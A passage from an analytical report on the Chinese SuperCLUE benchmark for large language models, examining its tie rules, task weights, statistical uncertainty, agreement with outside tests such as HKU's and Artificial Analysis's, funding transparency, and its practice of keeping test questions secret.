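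Ranks can also overstate how well a model placed. SuperCLUE doesn't skip numbers after a tie, so ERNIE ranked fourth in December with twelve ranked models ahead of it. GLM-4-Plus, the best Chinese model on the Hard part in October, fell to ninth among Chinese models there in December. One of the models that overtook it, Qwen2.5-72B, was the same model as in October, and its 1.2-point lead over GLM-4-Plus could easily be due to the new questions or chance.

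### The 2026 rounds

The July 2026 edition tested twelve Chinese models on six weighted tasks. 快科技 reported Qwen3.8-Max as first and Kimi-K3 as second, but they were only 0.8 points apart, so the tie rule would make them joint leaders. It also said in its headline that DeepSeek had missed the top three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was fourth by score, but only 0.35 points behind ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro, so the two would share second place under the tie rule.

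The order at the top also depended on the weights. Kimi-K3 scored 75.79 on agentic coding, 7.4 points more than Qwen3.8-Max, and coding counted for 25% of the total. If SuperCLUE had raised that weight to a third and reduced the others in proportion, Kimi-K3 would have had the higher total.

By November SuperCLUE had dropped science and task planning and added a task on very long texts. Qwen3.8-Max had led task planning by a wide margin in July. A later version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, scored about 43.2 in November's first round, 28 points below the July result. TechWeb places it among a group of models around fourth and fifth place. Two weeks later Qwen4-Max put Alibaba back in a tie for first.

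Those swings are too large to be chance, but it is hard to tell how much came from changes in the models and how much from changes in the test. On hallucination control, a task in both editions, Qwen3.8-Max was far ahead of its Chinese rivals in July, but the September version scored only about 33 in November, less than half of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 67.78. Either the later version was much worse at avoiding invented facts or, more likely, the task had changed greatly but kept its name. The September version's timeouts on coding problems can't explain much of the overall change. Even if coding had counted for as much as it did in July, Qwen4-Max's improvement on it would account for less than 4 of the 18 points the model gained overall.

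The tie rule is also less suitable for tests like these. If the coding task has 26 problems, each either solved or not, a score of 57.69% has a standard error of almost 10 points. If coding counts for a fifth of the total, that task alone would give the total a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the uncertainty, but not necessarily to less than a point. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's lead of 2.5 points over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in early November was enough for sole first place in China, but a different set of problems could have reversed their order.

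## Whether outside tests agree, and how independent the reports are

Several other groups tested many of the same models at about the same time as SuperCLUE. In early 2024 they mostly found the best Chinese models close behind GPT-4 Turbo, and a Chinese model came first in one test. By 2025 the results depended heavily on how hard the questions were.

### Early 2024: close in Chinese, further behind in English

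The Shanghai AI Laboratory released version 2.0 of its OpenCompass test on 30 January 2024. *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 61.8 out of 100, just ahead of Zhipu's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0. Chen Kai, a scientist at the laboratory, warned that similar totals did not mean equal ability. The Chinese models were close to GPT-4 Turbo in knowledge and language but well behind it in reasoning. Liu calls them competitive "especially in Chinese", so the test probably covered other languages too.

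That spring, Tsinghua University's SuperBench test of 14 models reached a similar result. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 led in understanding meaning, writing code and following human instructions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*. Chinese models did better on Chinese-language tasks, and ERNIE Bot 4.0 and GLM-4 were the best of the Chinese models. Tsinghua was not independent of GLM-4's developer, Zhipu. *State of AI* (2025), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, notes that Zhipu grew out of one of the university's research projects. But Tsinghua's test still put foreign models ahead overall.

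A team at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) rated Chinese models more favourably than SuperCLUE did. Zhenhui Jiang, Li and Miao (2024), in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* ("An evaluation of large language models in Chinese"), tested 14 models on more than 1,700 questions and tasks. At least three people marked each open-ended language answer. The team weighted the three parts of the test by averaging the weights proposed by nine specialists from universities and industry.

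| Part of the test (weight) | ERNIE Bot 4.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (40.56%) | 80.03 | 82.59 | 75.22 |
| School and university subjects (32.22%) | 73.07 | 67.82 | 77.19 |
| Safety and responsibility (27.22%) | 68.25 | 67.25 | 64.64 |
| Total | 74.58 | 73.66 | 72.97 |

By SuperCLUE's formula, GPT-4 Turbo was 1.2% behind ERNIE in the Hong Kong test, but SuperCLUE's own test three months later put it more than 4 points ahead. ERNIE led in Hong Kong because of the subject exams. Without them, and with the other two parts weighted in the same proportion, GPT-4 Turbo would lead by 1.1 points. Many of the subject questions came from Chinese school exams, which favour a model that knows the Chinese curriculum. The Hong Kong team put all three models in its top tier.

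The same study gives a reason for caution about judge models, which SuperCLUE relies on. The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose the better of two answers on four kinds of task. The trained judge ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo second and GPT-4 fifth, although people had given GPT-4 higher marks on all four. Jiang, Li and Miao suspect that the judge still favoured its own answers. They had also tried GPT-4 Turbo, one of SuperCLUE's four judges in April 2024, without extra training, but dropped it because it matched human preferences less than 45% of the time. This doesn't contradict the 93.80% agreement that SuperCLUE reported, because choosing between two similar answers is harder than giving each a plausible mark. But high agreement on marks doesn't guarantee that judges will rank close competitors correctly.

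In February the team repeated the exercise in English, with new questions and 16 models. *英文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (2024) ("An evaluation of large language models in English") ranks GPT-4 Turbo first, as the only model to score above 80. ERNIE Bot 4.0, the best Chinese model, came fifth with a score between 73 and 78. On the subject exams, it had led GPT-4 Turbo by 5 points in Chinese but trailed it by at least 6 in English. Language is only part of the reason, because the English exams also followed foreign curricula. Some of the weaker Chinese models mixed Chinese into their English answers, and MiniMax sometimes replied entirely in Chinese.

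### 2025: level on ordinary reasoning, far apart on olympiad problems

The best outside evidence that the gap narrowed comes from Artificial Analysis, which found that the American lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months by May 2025. Its index combines seven public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and code, all in English, and covers models released since 2022. Because the index uses the same tests for old and new models, its trend is easier to trust than one drawn from SuperCLUE's changing tests. The tests of early 2024 each show only one moment, so they can't show a trend. However, the Artificial Analysis document is a preliminary draft, some of its scores are estimates based on companies' claims, and newer models may have been trained on the public test questions.

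Artificial Analysis also agrees with SuperCLUE that China led in open-weight models by the end of 2024, but they differ on which models put it ahead. Artificial Analysis dates the lead to November 2024, when Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview overtook Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In SuperCLUE's December table, QwQ-32B-Preview was 5 points behind a smaller Llama model, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B put China ahead.

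HKU's 2025 tests show how much a test's difficulty matters. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presented a test of reasoning in text, and *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later presented two harder ones. All three were in Chinese. The last column applies SuperCLUE's formula.

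| Test | Best foreign model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | GPT-5 (Auto), 91.5 | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), 93 | −1.6% |
| Reasoning with images | GPT-5 (Thinking), 91 | Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), 85 | 6.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | GPT-5 (Thinking), 48 | Qwen 3 (Thinking) and Step R1-V-Mini, 28 | 42% |

The text test ranged from formal logic and school subjects to moral dilemmas. One question asked what to call your mother's sister's husband's son's elder brother's mother. The researchers wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions, and 38 postgraduates marked the answers. Twelve of the 36 models scored 87 or more, so the scores did little to distinguish the best models.

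OpenAI's strongest entry, GPT-5 (Thinking), was also missing from this test and was included only in the two later ones. It always reasons at length, while GPT-5 (Auto) does so only on some questions. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5 (Auto) sometimes failed to reason at length on hard questions, so Doubao placed first against a weaker setting of GPT-5.

That can't explain the olympiad result, though. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.5 points behind Doubao on the text questions, but scored 44 on the olympiad problems to Doubao's 20. The gap between Gemini and the best Chinese models on these problems was 36%. The problems came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its Chinese counterpart and similar contests. Three former members of olympiad training teams marked the solutions for correctness, logic and originality.

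Both tests were in the same language, so the most likely reason for the change is difficulty, together with the narrower subject. SuperCLUE's October 2024 report shows a milder version of the same pattern, in which the gap on the Hard part is more than twice the gap in the total. A small gap on a test that most good models pass is therefore weak evidence of how models compare on the hardest work.

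### Why months cannot be turned into percentages

Artificial Analysis's lead of under three months sounds like a figure that one could set beside SuperCLUE's percentages. But a lead in months measures how long ago the foreign leaders were where the best Chinese model is now, while SuperCLUE's gap measures how far apart their scores are today. The link between them is the speed at which the best foreign score has been rising:

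gap ≈ (points gained per month × lead in months) / best foreign score × 100%

Suppose the best foreign model scores 80 and leads by three months. The gap would be 12 points, or 15%, if foreign scores had been rising by 4 points a month, but only 1.5 points, or about 2%, if they had been rising by half a point a month. Because the rate of improvement varies between tests and over time, there is no fixed way to convert a lead in months into a gap in points or percent.

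The percentage gap and the lead in months can move separately. When OpenAI replaced o1-preview with the full o1, SuperCLUE's percentage gap nearly doubled. The lead in months did not jump, because the date when a foreign model first reached DeepSeek-V3's level had not changed. If neither country then releases a model for three months, the lead grows by three months while the percentage gap stays the same.

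### Cheung's argument that leadership depends on the measure

In a Jamestown Foundation article on the October 2024 report, Sunny Cheung argues that no single ranking can establish who leads in AI. Chinese models were strong in cost, scalability and local applications, including health care and cars, while foreign models led in reasoning, agent tasks, and tasks that combine text with images or other media. Countries also pursue different strategies, so a benchmark has to be interpreted in light of what its users want.

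SuperCLUE's reports largely agree about the strengths of foreign models. The October edition, which praised Chinese open-weight models, also showed those three foreign leads. In April 2024, ChinAI's first takeaway from the results was that a "significant gap" remained between Chinese models and GPT-4 Turbo, even when both the questions and the answers were in Chinese.

HKU's figures support Cheung's point, since one team, working in one language, found gaps from −1.6% to 42% within a year. They also complicate the claim about cost. In the text test, Yi-Lightning, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, cost $0.08 per thousand questions, but DeepSeek-R1 cost $6.77. That was more than OpenAI's o4-mini, despite DeepSeek-R1's low price per word, because it wrote such long answers.

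How useful each measure is depends on the purpose. A company that wants a Chinese-language customer service chatbot can reasonably ignore olympiad problems, but someone trying to predict which country will first build a model that can do original research should give them far more weight than the total score.

### Funding and company publicity

SuperCLUE calls itself independent and invites developers to apply for testing. It does not appear to have published its sources of income, test prices or a conflict-of-interest policy, so it is unknown whether developers pay. According to SourcePulse's *SuperCLUE by CLUEbenchmark*, a machine-written summary, its GitHub page encourages interested people and institutions to get in touch about collaborating, but that does not show whether any money is involved.

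闻菲 (Wen Fei, 2025), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet Synced, names SuperCLUE among the benchmarks whose scores affect a model's reputation and its developer's valuation. SenseTime has made particular use of SuperCLUE's results. Its announcement of SenseChat V5's narrow win over GPT-4 Turbo in May 2024 led to press coverage such as *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好* ("Chinese evaluator says Chinese model has officially overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, with better performance in Chinese"). That article did mention that the model was weak at code and that the sample questions were all in simplified Chinese.

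In December 2025, SenseTime announced that SenseNova V6.5 was "No.1 in China" for the year. The claim rests on one SuperCLUE test of models that handle both images and text, in which SenseNova V6.5 scored 75.35. SenseTime gave no total score for any foreign model in the announcement.

Companies have an incentive to publicise wins and keep quiet about defeats, so press coverage will make Chinese models look better than the full tables do, even if every test is fair. It would be more serious if developers could choose which results SuperCLUE publishes. There is no evidence that they can, but *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper discussed by Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found that some large companies had tested many private versions of a model on that leaderboard and could publish only the best. SuperCLUE used Chatbot Arena to check its own scores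 in April 2024.

In early 2024, HKU rated ERNIE higher relative to GPT-4 Turbo than SuperCLUE did. This is some evidence that SuperCLUE did not favour Chinese models, because a test that favoured them should have rated them higher than others did.

Bias towards particular Chinese companies is harder to rule out, and it is the kind that payments from developers would be most likely to cause. SuperCLUE's joint Chinese leaders in May 2025 were reasoning models from SenseTime and ByteDance. In HKU's text test that year, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) came first with 93, while SenseTime's SenseChat V6 (Thinking), probably SuperCLUE's joint leader or a close relative, scored 80 and tied for 23rd. The same team's test on olympiad problems reversed that order, with Jiang and colleagues giving SenseChat 27 and Doubao 20. Since the team's own two tests disagree about these models, a disagreement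 between SuperCLUE and HKU is no sign of favouritism.

### What outsiders can check

SuperCLUE publishes rankings, scores for parts of the test, sample questions and long slide decks. Readers can use these to recalculate a total, but not to repeat a test. The GitHub page contains no commands for running one, according to SourcePulse. CLUEbenchmark, the team's GitHub account, lists two users' requests for sample code and for the leaderboard's scoring method as open. The team released more with its older benchmark, CLUE, which CLUEbenchmark describes as including datasets and baseline models. It describes SuperCLUE simply as a benchmark.

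SuperCLUE does not seem to have explained why it withholds most of its questions, but there is good reason to. Jiang, Li and Miao point out that exam questions are easy to find online and can end up in models' training data. A model may then reproduce an answer from that data that it could not have worked out, which makes its score too high. The HKU team tried to limit this by changing the numbers in mathematics problems and using recent or unpublished exams.

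Keeping the questions secret does not fully protect the test, because SuperCLUE reaches most leading models through an API or a website, which sends each question through the developer's own servers. A developer could store the questions, although nothing suggests that any has. Only models that SuperCLUE runs from downloaded copies avoid this risk.

Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking for ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, and they can tell whether a new edition is harder only by comparing the scores of models tested on both editions. SuperCLUE could fix much of this at little risk by publishing the questions, answers and judges' marks from retired editions. The multiple-choice test of May 2023 would be an obvious place to start, since the 30.12% gap comes from it.
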